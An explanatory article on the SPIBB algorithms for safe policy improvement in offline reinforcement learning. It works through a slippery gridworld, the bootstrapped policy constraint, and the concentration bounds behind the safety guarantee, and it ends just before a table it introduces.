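# The safety guarantees of Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB

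## What problem do the two algorithms solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Usually it learns by trial and error. In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions out and has to produce a new decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Suppose a hospital has a treatment rule that works tolerably well and years of records made under it, and an algorithm proposes a new rule. Before switching, the hospital wants to know, without testing the new rule on patients, whether it could do worse than the old one. Researchers in safe policy improvement look for algorithms that come with a guarantee about this.

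Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is one such method. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes presented it in 2019 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It changes the old rule where the record holds plenty of examples and falls back on that rule where the record holds too few. Two algorithms implement this, Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB (read "pi b" and "pi at most b"), and they differ in one constraint.

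### The decision process and the data

Both algorithms work on a finite Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and rewards. A 5 × 5 grid from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, the 2018 workshop version of the SPIBB paper, serves as a running example. The 25 squares are the states, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and tries to reach the top right one. The floor is slippery, so an action moves the agent in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current square and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal. If it runs into a wall, it loses 10 points and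 stays where it was.

P(x′|x, a) is the probability of landing in state x′ after taking action a in state x, and R(x, a) is the average reward for taking that action there. For example, going up from a square in the middle of the top row has a 75% chance of hitting the wall, which gives a reward of −10, so R(x, up) = 0.75 × (−10) = −7.5.

A policy π gives each action a probability in each state, written π(a|x). In the starting square, for example, a policy might assign probability 0.45 each to up and right, and 0.05 each to down and left. The baseline policy, π_b, is the one used to collect the record. SPIBB needs π_b's probabilities as an input.

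The discounted return of an episode is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes late rewards worth less than early ones. The shortest route across the grid takes eight moves. With γ = 0.95, an agent that follows it without a slip has a return of 100 × 0.95⁷, about 69.8. An agent that first bumps into a wall and then takes the same route has a return of −10 + 100 × 0.95⁸, about 56.3.

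The performance of a policy π in a process M, written ρ(π, M), is its expected discounted return from the initial state. A policy that produced only the two episodes above, equally often, would have a performance of about 63.1. The notation includes M because the same policy performs differently in different processes, and nobody knows the true MDP, M*, in which the new policy will run.

What the algorithm does have is the dataset D, a list of transitions. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, for example (bottom left, up, 0, the square above). The count N_D(x, a) is the number of times that action a occurs in state x in the list, and N_D(x, a, x′) is the number of those occasions that ended in x′. Dividing one by the other gives the transition probabilities of the estimated MDP, M̂:

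P̂(x′|x, a) = N_D(x, a, x′) / N_D(x, a)

For rewards, M̂ uses the observed mean. M̂ is called the maximum-likelihood model because no other model makes the recorded data more probable. Suppose the baseline took the action "up" 20 times from a square in the middle of the grid and ended above it 14 times, to the left 3 times, to the right twice and below once. M̂ then estimates the probabilities as 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which is close to the true values of 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. But if the baseline took that action only once, M̂ assigns probability 1 to whatever happened.

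### Why not simply optimise the model?

The obvious way to use M̂ is to compute the best policy in it and deploy that. The SPIBB papers call this Basic RL.

The square in the middle of the top row is an example of how this goes wrong. The sensible action there is right, towards the goal, which works 75% of the time. Suppose the baseline tried up exactly once in that square, and the agent happened to slip to the right. In M̂, going up then always moves the agent right, with no penalty. The data include enough attempts at going right for M̂ to reflect that it sometimes fails, so the best policy in M̂ goes up instead. In the true grid, that policy hits the wall three times on average, losing 30 points, before the agent leaves the square. The agent is then equally likely to move left or right.

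An error like that has only a 10% chance of occurring, but a dataset can contain many state-action pairs that were observed only once. With 20 such pairs, each with a 10% chance of a misleadingly good result, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Maximisation then selects the action with the highest estimate, whether or not that estimate is accurate. Because the value of a square depends on the squares it leads to, one overestimate can also lead the policy towards it from the surrounding squares.

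More data reduces this problem only slowly. For its map of the grid, the workshop paper used 12 million trajectories (episodes from start to finish) from a baseline that mostly took good actions. Some pairs occurred in every trajectory, some about once in a million, and some never. The rare actions also tend to be the dangerous ones, because a sensible baseline avoids them. The expected number of transitions seen exactly once falls as the dataset grows, but for moves into a wall it peaks at around 1,000 trajectories. Basic RL's performance also dips there, with policies that were worse on average after 1,000 trajectories than after 10.

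The paper attributes the dip to rare state-action pairs, and the initial values used in the experiment are consistent with that explanation. Basic RL needs a starting value for pairs that are absent from the data. The reported runs used zero, which is low in a grid where all the values are positive. An action with no observations therefore looks unattractive, but one lucky observation can make it look excellent. As the dataset grows from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, it gains many first observations of dangerous actions. Starting instead from the highest possible return, which made every untried action look excellent, gave awful results. The paper conjectures that most practical applications have the same problem at some scale. One small grid can't establish that, though the mechanism doesn't depend on the grid.

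Theory gives Basic RL little protection either. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, bounded how far its policy can fall below the best possible one. Let e(x, a) be a limit on the total error in a pair's estimated transition probabilities, and R_max the largest reward in absolute value. The loss is then at most

2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest e(x, a) over all pairs)

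A single state-action pair without data makes this bound useless. Its e(x, a) has to be 2, the maximum, and with γ = 0.95 the bound is then 38 times the largest possible difference in performance between two policies. Petrik and colleagues add that such a policy is not guaranteed to be safe.

### A guarantee measured against the baseline

An alternative is to treat the MDP itself as uncertain and to ask for a policy that holds up across the plausible candidates. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, started from the observation that a strategy often performs very differently from what its designer expected, because the parameters behind it are estimates. Under their percentile criterion, a policy has to reach a stated performance y with high probability:

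P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over MDPs, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. The user chooses δ, and the best policy is the one with the highest y. The criterion is pessimistic when δ is small and lenient when it is large. An earlier conference paper by Delage and Mannor, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, presented the criterion as a trade-off between pessimism and leniency.

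For safe policy improvement, the fixed level y gives way to the baseline's own performance, less a tolerance ζ. The workshop paper writes the adapted problem as

maximise E[ ρ(π, M) | D ] subject to P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose 100 MDPs are equally plausible, δ = 0.05, ζ = 0, and the baseline scores 48 in every MDP. A policy that scores 70 in ninety of the MDPs and −20 in the other ten averages 61, but it fails the safety criterion because it falls below the baseline in 10% of the MDPs, more than the 5% allowed. A policy that scores 50 in every MDP passes, even though its average is lower.

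Here, "safe" refers only to average return, and the guarantee covers uncertainty about which MDP is the true one. A policy can meet the guarantee and still have an occasional disastrous episode if its average return is high enough, so anyone who needs to avoid disaster in every episode needs a different kind of guarantee.

Finding the best policy under the percentile criterion is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method does it in reasonable time for every large problem. Petrik and colleagues worked with a set in place of the probability distribution. Their uncertainty set Ξ contains every MDP whose transition probabilities lie within e(x, a) of the estimates, for every pair. If the limits e(x, a) are generous enough for Ξ to contain the true MDP with probability 1 − δ, then anything that holds throughout Ξ also holds in the true MDP with at least that probability. They then looked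 for the policy with the best worst-case advantage:

maximise over π: the minimum, over all M in Ξ, of ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)

Both terms use the same M, so the new policy and the baseline are compared within each MDP. Suppose the baseline's performance ranges from 40 to 60 over Ξ, and a new policy does exactly 5 points better in every member. Comparing them within each MDP always gives an improvement of 5. A more common test compares the new policy's worst case, 45, with the baseline's best case, 60, and so rejects an improvement that is certain. The baseline would fail that test against itself, because its worst case, 40, is below its best case.

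This problem is also NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues proved that even finding the worst MDP for one given policy is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm avoids this difficulty by assuming that the estimates for the baseline's own actions contain no error, an assumption that *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* calls hazardous.

The SPIBB reformulation keeps the comparison with the baseline inside each MDP and changes what the policy has to maximise:

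maximise ρ(π, M̂) subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ

The objective now involves only M̂, which the algorithm can compute with directly, and only the constraint guards against errors in M̂. Ξ here also limits the error in the rewards, which Petrik and colleagues assumed to be known. The baseline always satisfies the constraint, so at least one policy is acceptable. A policy that satisfies the inequality in the true MDP is called a ζ-approximate safe improvement, though it can be worse than the baseline unless ζ = 0. With ζ = 5, for example, it can be up to 5 points worse.

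### What SPIBB does instead of solving it

SPIBB maximises performance in M̂ over a smaller, safer set of policies, in which an estimate that is too high by chance cannot raise a rare pair's probability above the baseline's. This does not solve the problem optimally, but it takes only about as much computation as Basic RL. Checking a policy against every MDP in Ξ would bring back the difficulty that ruled out the earlier formulations.

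The restriction can rule out better policies. Suppose the user requires ten observations of a state-action pair before the algorithm may favour it, and one pair has nine, all with excellent results. A full solution of the constrained problem might choose that action more often than the baseline does, but SPIBB can't. The workshop paper acknowledges that SPIBB gives up the optimal safe policy in exchange for a guarantee that is easy to obtain.

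The idea of separating what the data determine from what they don't comes from Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*. In their framework, a learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, and every other answer must be accurate. They illustrate it with an agent that has to find the lowest-cost of three paths, where the top path costs 12 and the middle one 13. After one walk along the middle path, an agent that fits a natural-looking formula to the costs it observed will estimate the top path at 14 and keep taking the middle path forever. If the agent instead works out which costs its data determine, it finds that the cost of one kind of edge on the top path is still unknown, tries that path, and discovers that its total cost is lower.

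In that example, as in the exploration algorithms that Li and colleagues had in mind, "I don't know" is a reason to collect more data. A batch algorithm can't do that, so SPIBB follows the baseline instead, which is the "baseline bootstrapping" in its name.

The first version of the paper, from December 2017, applied this idea in two ways. The value-based variants replaced the model's estimate of a rare pair's value with an estimate of that action's value under the baseline. This estimate needs at least a few observations of the pair, and these variants turned out to be unsafe on small datasets. The policy-based variants restricted the probabilities that the new policy may assign to rare pairs. The 2018 workshop version no longer included the value-based variants. It still included a policy-based variant that banned rare actions altogether, although this variant sometimes proved unsafe in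 the grid. The 2019 ICML paper keeps only the other two policy-based variants.

Π_b-SPIBB gives every rare action the same probability as the baseline does and optimises the rest. The resulting policy has been proven to be a ζ-approximate safe improvement with probability at least 1 − δ. Π_≤b-SPIBB gives each rare action at most the baseline's probability, so it can drop one that looks bad, but it was introduced without such a proof.

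## How does Π_b-SPIBB decide where to copy the baseline?

Π_b-SPIBB decides by counting. The user chooses a count threshold, N∧ (read "N wedge"), and every state-action pair that occurs fewer than N∧ times in the dataset goes into the bootstrapped set:

𝔅 = { (x, a) : N_D(x, a) < N∧ }

For these pairs, the algorithm copies the baseline's probabilities. The other pairs are free, so the algorithm may raise or lower their probabilities. The term "bootstrapped" here is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling a dataset.

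Suppose N∧ = 10 and the dataset contains 60 visits to one square of the grid, where the baseline went right 35 times, up 20 times, left 4 times and down once. Left and down belong to 𝔅 because their counts are below 10, regardless of how good their outcomes were. The algorithm therefore copies the baseline for those two actions in this square and optimises the choice between right and up.

Written as a constraint on the new policy, the rule is

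π(a|x) = π_b(a|x) for every (x, a) in 𝔅

Π_b is the set of all policies that satisfy this constraint. It always contains the baseline. Π_b-SPIBB searches Π_b for the policy with the highest performance in M̂.

### The procedure

The search is a form of policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It runs as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in D, and build M̂ from the same data.
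2. Put every pair with a count below N∧ into 𝔅.
3. Take the baseline as the current policy.
4. Evaluate the current policy in M̂.
5. In each state, keep the bootstrapped actions at their baseline probabilities and give all the remaining probability to the free action with the highest estimated value.
6. Repeat the evaluation and the improvement until nothing changes.

Evaluating a policy means computing its action values. Q(x, a) is the expected discounted return of an agent that takes action a in state x and follows the current policy from then on. In M̂, these values satisfy

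Q(x, a) = R̂(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P̂(x′|x, a) Σ_a′ π(a′|x′) Q(x′, a′)

where R̂ is the observed mean reward. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. There is one such equation for each pair, so the grid gives 100 linear equations with 100 unknowns. *spibb.py*, part of the code that Laroche and colleagues published, solves them exactly by inverting a matrix. It stops when two successive tables of values differ by no more than a billionth, or after about 1,000 rounds if that never happens.

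One policy improvement step is often not enough, because a better choice in one state changes the values of the states that lead to it. For example, in state x of a small process with γ = 0.9, going left earns 5 and ends the episode, while going right earns nothing and leads to state y. The baseline chooses left and right equally often, and neither action is bootstrapped. In y, all three actions end the episode. The good one earns 10, the poor one earns 0, and the rare one has earned 0 the few times it occurred. The baseline takes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the rare one is bootstrapped.

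Under the baseline, y is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so going right from x is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the algorithm chooses left in x. In the same round, it moves the poor action's probability in y to the good action, raising it to 0.8. In the next evaluation, y is worth 8 and going right is worth 7.2, so the algorithm switches to right in x. Another round changes nothing, and the search ends. The estimated performance has risen from 3.85 to 5 and then to 7.2. Without the constraint it would have reached 9, because the rare action's 20% would also have moved to the good action.

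### The improvement step

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* gives the improvement step as its Algorithm 1, the "greedy projection" of the action values on Π_b. In each state x, it sets

- π_new(a|x) = π_b(a|x) for every bootstrapped action a
- π_new(a|x) = the sum of π_b(a′|x) over all free actions a′, if a is the free action with the highest Q(x, a)
- π_new(a|x) = 0 for every other free action

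The paper illustrates the step with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Estimated value Q | Baseline probability | In 𝔅? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 |

The bootstrapped actions a₁ and a₄ keep their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The baseline splits the remaining 0.7 between a₂ and a₃, but the algorithm gives all of it to a₃, which has the higher estimated value of the two. Although a₄ has the highest estimate and a₁ the lowest, their probabilities don't change because both estimates rest on too few observations.

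Putting all 0.7 on a₃ gives the state its highest value under the current Q estimates, where that value is the sum of π(a|x)Q(x, a) over the state's actions. Each 0.1 of probability moved from a₂ to a₃ adds 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1 to this sum, so moving all 0.4 raises it from 2.6 to 3.0.

An unconstrained step would put all the probability on a₄ and raise the sum to 4.0. Now suppose that a₄'s few good results were luck and its true value is 0, while the other three estimates are correct. In this state, the unconstrained policy is then worth 0, the baseline 1.8 and the Π_b-SPIBB policy 2.2. Π_b-SPIBB still gains 0.4 over the baseline, because both policies take a₄ equally often and its value cancels in the comparison. But if a₄ really is worth 4, Π_b-SPIBB misses a further 1.0 that the unconstrained policy would gain.

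This protection applies only to the choice of action within the state. The estimate for a₄ still contributes to the state's overall value with a weight of 0.2. In the unlucky case, the state's value is 3.0 in M̂ but 2.2 in reality, which can make the policy move there too often from neighbouring states.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) divides many of the existing algorithms into those that restrict the set of policies, as SPIBB does, and those that lower the estimated values of uncertain actions. The paper's own R-MIN lowers the values. In every round of evaluation, it gives each rare pair the lowest value that any process with the same rewards could produce. In the four-action state, a₁ and a₄ would then both rank below a₃, and a greedy step would give a₃ probability 1. The agent would never take a₄, which avoids the risk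 that a₄ is bad but also loses the benefit if it is good. If a₄ were really worth 10, the baseline would be worth 3.8 in this state, the R-MIN policy 3, and the Π_b-SPIBB policy 4.2.

### States that cannot change

If every action in a state is bootstrapped, the new policy copies the baseline there. Algorithm 1 as printed would look for the best free action in an empty list, so *spibb.py* checks for this case and skips that step. If no action is bootstrapped, the best action gets probability 1, as in ordinary policy iteration.

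With exactly one free action, the policy doesn't change either. That action receives all the probability that the baseline gives to free actions, which is just its own. If a₂ had also been rare in the example above, a₃ would have stayed at 0.3. The policy can therefore change only in states with at least two free actions, and such a state needs at least 2N∧ visits in the dataset. With N∧ = 10, that is 20 visits, or more if the baseline strongly prefers one action.

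Π_b-SPIBB cannot improve a baseline that always takes the same action in each state. The data such a baseline collects never includes the other actions, so they belong to 𝔅 and keep their probability of zero. To find an improvement, the algorithm needs a baseline that varies its actions in at least some frequently visited states.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold N∧ puts more pairs into 𝔅 and keeps the policy closer to the baseline. Once N∧ exceeds the largest count in the dataset, every pair is in 𝔅 and the algorithm returns the baseline unchanged. This can happen at a lower threshold, once every state has at most one action outside 𝔅.

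When N∧ = 0, no count can be below the threshold, so 𝔅 is empty. Π_b then contains every policy, so the algorithm becomes Basic RL and has the same problems with rare pairs.

Published definitions differ, however, on how to treat a pair with a count of exactly N∧. The ICML paper puts pairs with counts "smaller than" N∧ into 𝔅, and the conference slides for *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* use the same strict inequality. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which presents a more gradual version of the method, describes N∧ as the minimal number of samples for a pair to count as well known. Under these definitions, ten observations are enough to make a pair free when N∧ = 10.

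In *spibb.py*, a pair is free only if its count is greater than N∧, so when N∧ is 10 it needs at least eleven samples. Scholl and colleagues also write the bootstrapped set with ≤ instead of <, as do two later papers that build on SPIBB, *More for Less* (2023) and *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023). But all three describe the set in words as the pairs with fewer than N∧ samples.

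Requiring one extra observation is more cautious and hardly matters when N∧ is 10 or 100, but it does matter when N∧ = 0. Under the code's rule, a pair that never occurs in the data stays bootstrapped because its count of 0 is not greater than 0. Setting the threshold to zero in the code therefore doesn't quite reproduce Basic RL, for which the file has a separate, unconstrained option.

### Pairs that never occur

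A state-action pair with no observations has no estimate, because the formula for P̂ would divide 0 by 0. For any N∧ of 1 or more, the pair belongs to 𝔅, so the new policy copies its probability from the baseline. But if that probability is nonzero, the evaluation step still needs a value for the pair, and the programmer has to choose one by convention.

In the published code, *modelTransitions.py* builds M̂ and by default sets all the transition probabilities of such a pair to zero. This in effect ends the episode there with no later reward, so the action gets a value of 0. Comments in the file describe two alternatives, in which the action either leads to every state with equal probability or leaves the agent where it is. The second is the worst case in the environment the researchers wrote the code for.

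Suppose a₁ in the four-action example had never occurred. The default convention would then lower its value from 1 to 0, and the value of the state under the new policy from 3.0 to 2.9. Every policy in Π_b takes a₁ with probability 0.1 in that state, so the convention gives no direct reason to prefer a₂ or a₃. It can still affect choices in other states by making this state slightly less worth reaching.

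A method without bootstrapping is at greater risk because it can choose the action with the invented value. Scholl and colleagues found this problem in DUIPI, an algorithm that lowers each estimated value in proportion to its estimated uncertainty. The way DUIPI estimated transition probabilities allowed it to choose state-action pairs absent from the data, which they describe as highly dangerous. They changed it to give such pairs zero probability wherever possible, and its performance improved strongly.

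### Does the search find the best policy in Π_b?

By Theorem 1 in the ICML paper, Π_b-SPIBB converges to a policy that is Π_b-optimal in M̂, which means that no other policy in Π_b has a higher performance in M̂. The search therefore doesn't get stuck at a suboptimal policy, even though it changes one state at a time based on current estimates.

The argument that Π_b-SPIBB finds an optimal policy within Π_b in M̂ is close to the one for ordinary policy iteration. The constraint applies to each state separately, so a change in one state never limits what the algorithm may do in another. Moving probability to a free action with a higher estimated value cannot lower the value of any state in M̂, and it raises the value of at least one. The algorithm therefore never returns to a policy it has already improved on. Each improvement step selects at most one free action per state, which leaves a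 finite number of possible policies (at most 4²⁵ in the grid, about 10¹⁵), so the search must end. At that point, no state has a free action better than the one the policy already uses, so the policy is optimal within Π_b.

The paper's own proof is shorter. It rewrites M̂ as a semi-MDP, in which one action can last several steps. This removes the constraint, and the proof then relies on a known convergence result for semi-MDPs.

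Because the baseline belongs to Π_b, the final policy performs at least as well as the baseline in M̂. But Theorem 1 applies only to M̂, not to the true MDP.

### The same policy without a model

The procedure so far is model-based because it builds M̂ and computes with it. A model-free algorithm instead learns the action values directly from the recorded transitions. For each transition, it computes a target, an estimate of Q(x, a) from that one example, and adjusts Q until each value matches the average of its targets.

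For a transition with reward r and next state x′, the Π_b-SPIBB target is

y = r + γ × [ B + F × (the highest Q(x′, a′) among the free actions in x′) ]

B is the sum of π_b(a′|x′)Q(x′, a′) over the bootstrapped actions in x′, and F is the baseline's total probability on the free actions there. The expression in square brackets is the value of x′ after Algorithm 1 improves the policy in that state.

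Suppose a transition earns no reward and ends in the four-action state from the table, with γ = 0.95. Then B = 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.9, F = 0.7, and the highest free value is 3, so the target is 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.7 × 3) = 2.85. The standard target uses the highest value of any action, so it gives a₄'s doubtful estimate full weight and equals 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. When 𝔅 is empty, the two formulas are identical.

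According to Theorem 3, in a finite MDP exactly one table of action values agrees with all these targets, and it is the table for the policy that the model-based version finds. There can be only one because γ is below 1. For example, with γ = 0.95, if the largest difference between two tables is 10, the targets computed from them differ by at most 9.5, so the tables cannot both match their own targets.

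The table is the same as in the model-based version because averaging over transitions is equivalent to using M̂. In the earlier example, the baseline chose up 20 times from a square and landed in the square above 14 times. Fourteen of the 20 targets therefore use the value of the square above, so its weight is 0.70, the same as its probability under P̂. A pair with no transitions has no targets to average, so the model-free version also needs a convention for such pairs.

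The model-free form is useful when there are too many states for a table, for example when a state consists of a position and a speed. SPIBB-DQN trains a neural network to fit the targets above, just as the standard algorithm DQN (deep Q-network) does with the ordinary targets. With so many states, exactly the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so nearly every ordinary count would be 0 or 1. SPIBB-DQN instead uses pseudo-counts, which also count similar states, but with less weight.

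In the paper's experiments, each recorded transition with the same action adds 1 − d to a state-action pair's pseudo-count, where d is the distance between the recorded state and the pair's state. It adds nothing if d is 1 or more. Three such transitions at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 would give a pseudo-count of 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3. Theorem 3 doesn't extend to this setting because it assumes a finite MDP and a separate value for each state-action pair.

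### Computational cost

With a table, bootstrapping adds almost no computation to policy iteration. Counting the pairs takes one pass through the dataset, and Algorithm 1 takes time proportional to the number of actions in each state. Most of the computation in *spibb.py* is policy evaluation, which Basic RL also requires. The ICML paper describes the increase as insignificant but doesn't formally analyze the running time, because that depends on the implementation of policy iteration.

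Pseudo-counts can take much longer to compute. For a dataset of 10,000 transitions, computing them took about 20 minutes, nearly as long as the 25 minutes needed to train the network. The time for pseudo-counts grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 100,000 transitions would take about 33 hours.

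## How wrong can transition probabilities estimated from counts be?

Π_b-SPIBB may change the policy on a state-action pair once the dataset holds N∧ observations of it. Those observations still give only estimates, so the safety guarantee needs a limit on how far the estimates can be from the truth. The limit is

ε = √( (2/N) × log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) )

where N is the number of observations of the pair, |X| the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and log the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair with at least N observations has an error of at most ε.

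"Error" here means the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true transition probabilities:

Σ_x′ |P̂(x′|x, a) − P(x′|x, a)|

In the earlier example with 20 attempts at going up, M̂ has probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 instead of the true 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, so the L1 error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. For the square in the top row where the agent tried up once and slipped to the right, M̂ gives probability 1 to an outcome whose true probability is 0.10, so the error is 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.8. The L1 error can never exceed 2, because the estimated and the true probabilities each add up to 1.

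### A single set of outcomes

The derivation starts with one pair and one set of successor states, for example the set containing only the square to the left. Each of the N attempts either ends in this set or doesn't, and M̂'s estimate of the probability of ending there is the fraction of attempts that did. This is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from N tosses.

Hoeffding's inequality from 1963 covers this case. As Devroye (1991), in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation*, states it, independent random variables X₁, …, X_N with each X_i between a_i and b_i satisfy

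P( |Σ(X_i − E X_i)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)² )

The factor 2 in front covers errors in both directions, so it drops out for overestimates alone. If X_i is 1 when attempt i ends in the set and 0 otherwise, the probability that M̂ overestimates the set's probability by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²). For t = 0.1, this bound is 13.5% after 100 attempts and 0.03% after 400.

### Where 2^|X| comes from

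The total overestimate equals the total underestimate, because the true and estimated probabilities each add up to 1. Each total is therefore half of the L1 error. In the example with 20 attempts, M̂ overestimates left by 0.05 and underestimates up by 0.05. So if the L1 error is at least ε, M̂ overestimates the combined probability of some set of states by at least ε/2, namely the set of all the states it overestimates.

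Nobody knows in advance which set that will be, so the proof has to cover all of them. With 25 states there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 sets of states. Two of these can't cause an error, because the empty set always has probability 0 and the set of all states always has probability 1.

The proof covers the rest with the union bound, the rule that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The rule holds whether or not the events are independent. The bound is loose when the events are likely but close when they are rare. For 20 independent events with a 10% chance each, the sum is 200% and the true probability is 88%. If each has a 0.1% chance instead, the sum is 2% and the true probability is 1.98%.

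Setting t = ε/2 in exp(−2Nt²) gives exp(−Nε²/2) for each set, and adding up the sets gives

P( L1 error ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|X| − 2) exp(−Nε²/2)

Weissman and colleagues published this inequality in 2003 as a Hewlett-Packard Labs technical report, and Petrik and colleagues base their own error bound on it. If one of the grid's pairs has 100 observations, the inequality limits the probability of an error of 0.7 or more to 0.08%. For an error of 0.5 or more, the right-hand side is about 125, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1. The inequality goes from useless to very strong within a narrow range of ε because the exponential multiplies such a large number.

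Solving for ε puts 2^|X| inside a logarithm and a square root, so the error limit grows only with the square root of the number of states. One might hope to remove the number of states altogether, and a 2017 lemma by Agrawal and Jia appeared to do so. With 100 observations and 90% confidence, it would limit the L1 error to 0.21 for any number of states. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, argued that the lemma may not be correct. They studied an action that leads to every state with equal probability and showed that, for large N, its average L1 error is close to

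√( 2(|X| − 1) / (πN) )

For 25 states and 100 observations, the average error is about 0.39, nearly twice the supposed limit. The error also stays close to its average, so a few extreme cases don't explain the difference. The error therefore does depend on √|X|, at least for actions that can lead to any state.

Qian and colleagues also quote a 1983 inequality by Devroye whose error limit, 5√(log(3/δ)/N), doesn't contain the number of states. The number of states still matters because the inequality applies only when the failure probability δ is at most 3 exp(−4|X|/5), which is about 6 in a billion for 25 states.

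In the grid, however, an action leads to at most four squares. Four squares have only 16 subsets, so 16 could replace 2²⁵ in a proof if we knew which four squares each action can lead to. The general formula does not require this knowledge. *More for Less* points out that the exponent |X| is used in place of the largest number of successors any action has, and derives tighter limits from this.

### All pairs at once, and the rewards

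A policy can pass through many states, so the guarantee needs accurate estimates for all relevant state-action pairs at the same time. The grid has 25 × 4 = 100 pairs. If the error for each pair has at most a δ/100 chance of exceeding its limit, then by a second union bound, the chance that any of the errors does is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the allowed chance for each pair is 0.001.

Petrik and colleagues round 2^|X| − 2 up to 2^|X| and set the failure probability of a pair equal to its share of δ:

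2^|X| exp(−Nε²/2) = δ / (|X||A|)

Solving for ε gives √( (2/N) log( |X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ). This is the formula at the start of the section without the first 2 in the logarithm. The rewards are assumed to be known, so only the estimated transition probabilities can be wrong.

SPIBB also estimates the rewards. If they lie between −R_max and R_max, each one has a range of 2R_max, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

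P( |R̂(x, a) − R(x, a)| > εR_max ) ≤ 2 exp(−Nε²/2)

The bound on the reward error has the same exponential as the bound for the transitions, so one value of ε can limit both errors if the reward error is measured in units of R_max. Proposition 1 of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* combines the two bounds and adds a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. One can read this factor as splitting δ equally between the transitions and the rewards.

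The extra factor is unnecessary. The transitions contribute 2^|X| − 2 terms and the rewards contribute 2, which add up to the 2^|X| terms that Petrik and colleagues had already allowed for. The factor makes little difference, though, raising ε from 0.70 to 0.71 for the grid with 100 observations.

The reward part of the bound is very loose. In the running example R_max is 100, so after 100 attempts at going up from the middle of the top row, the bound allows the mean reward to be wrong by 71 points. The real reward there is either −10 or 0, and its mean over 100 attempts typically differs from −7.5 by less than half a point. The bound uses only the largest possible reward anywhere in the process, so the 100 points at the goal loosen it even for squares far from the goal.

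### The independence assumption

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, and the formula treats N as a fixed number. Petrik and colleagues assume that both conditions hold, with N(x, a) samples drawn from each pair's true transition distribution. A generator that can start from any state could produce such data. Data from a baseline that walks through the grid are slightly different, because the outcome of an action affects which states the baseline visits next and therefore how often each pair occurs.

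By the Markov property, each time the agent takes action a in state x, the next state is drawn from P(·|x, a) independently of what happened before. But the count can still carry information about the outcomes. Suppose an action returns to the same state half the time and otherwise ends the episode, the baseline always takes it, and the dataset consists of one episode. If the count is 10, the action must have returned to the state nine times and then ended the episode. M̂ then estimates the probabilities as 0.9 and 0.1, an L1 error of 0.8. An error that large is certain in this process when the count is 10, whereas for ten independent draws with two possible outcomes its probability is at most 2 exp(−3.2), about 8%.

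The damage in the example is limited because the episode reaches ten attempts only 0.2% of the time. A third union bound, over the possible counts, also repairs the proof. The outcomes for each pair can be treated as an endless list drawn in advance, with each attempt using the next entry. The estimate after n attempts then depends on the first n entries, which are independent. If the error limit holds for every n up to the largest possible count, it also holds for the count that occurs. For counts up to 10,000, this adds log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 to the logarithm and makes ε about 17% larger in the grid. The published formula omits this term, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* proves Proposition 1 only by referring to the argument by Petrik and colleagues.

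The other two union bounds don't require independence, so they hold even though different pairs come from the same trajectories and an action's reward often depends on the next state.

### What the formula gives for the grid

For 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the logarithm is about 24.9. The subsets of states contribute 17.3, the 100 state-action pairs 4.6, the confidence level 2.3 and the factor 2 the other 0.7. The table compares the resulting ε with the average L1 error in the estimated probabilities for an ordinary move in the middle of the grid, calculated from the true probabilities.

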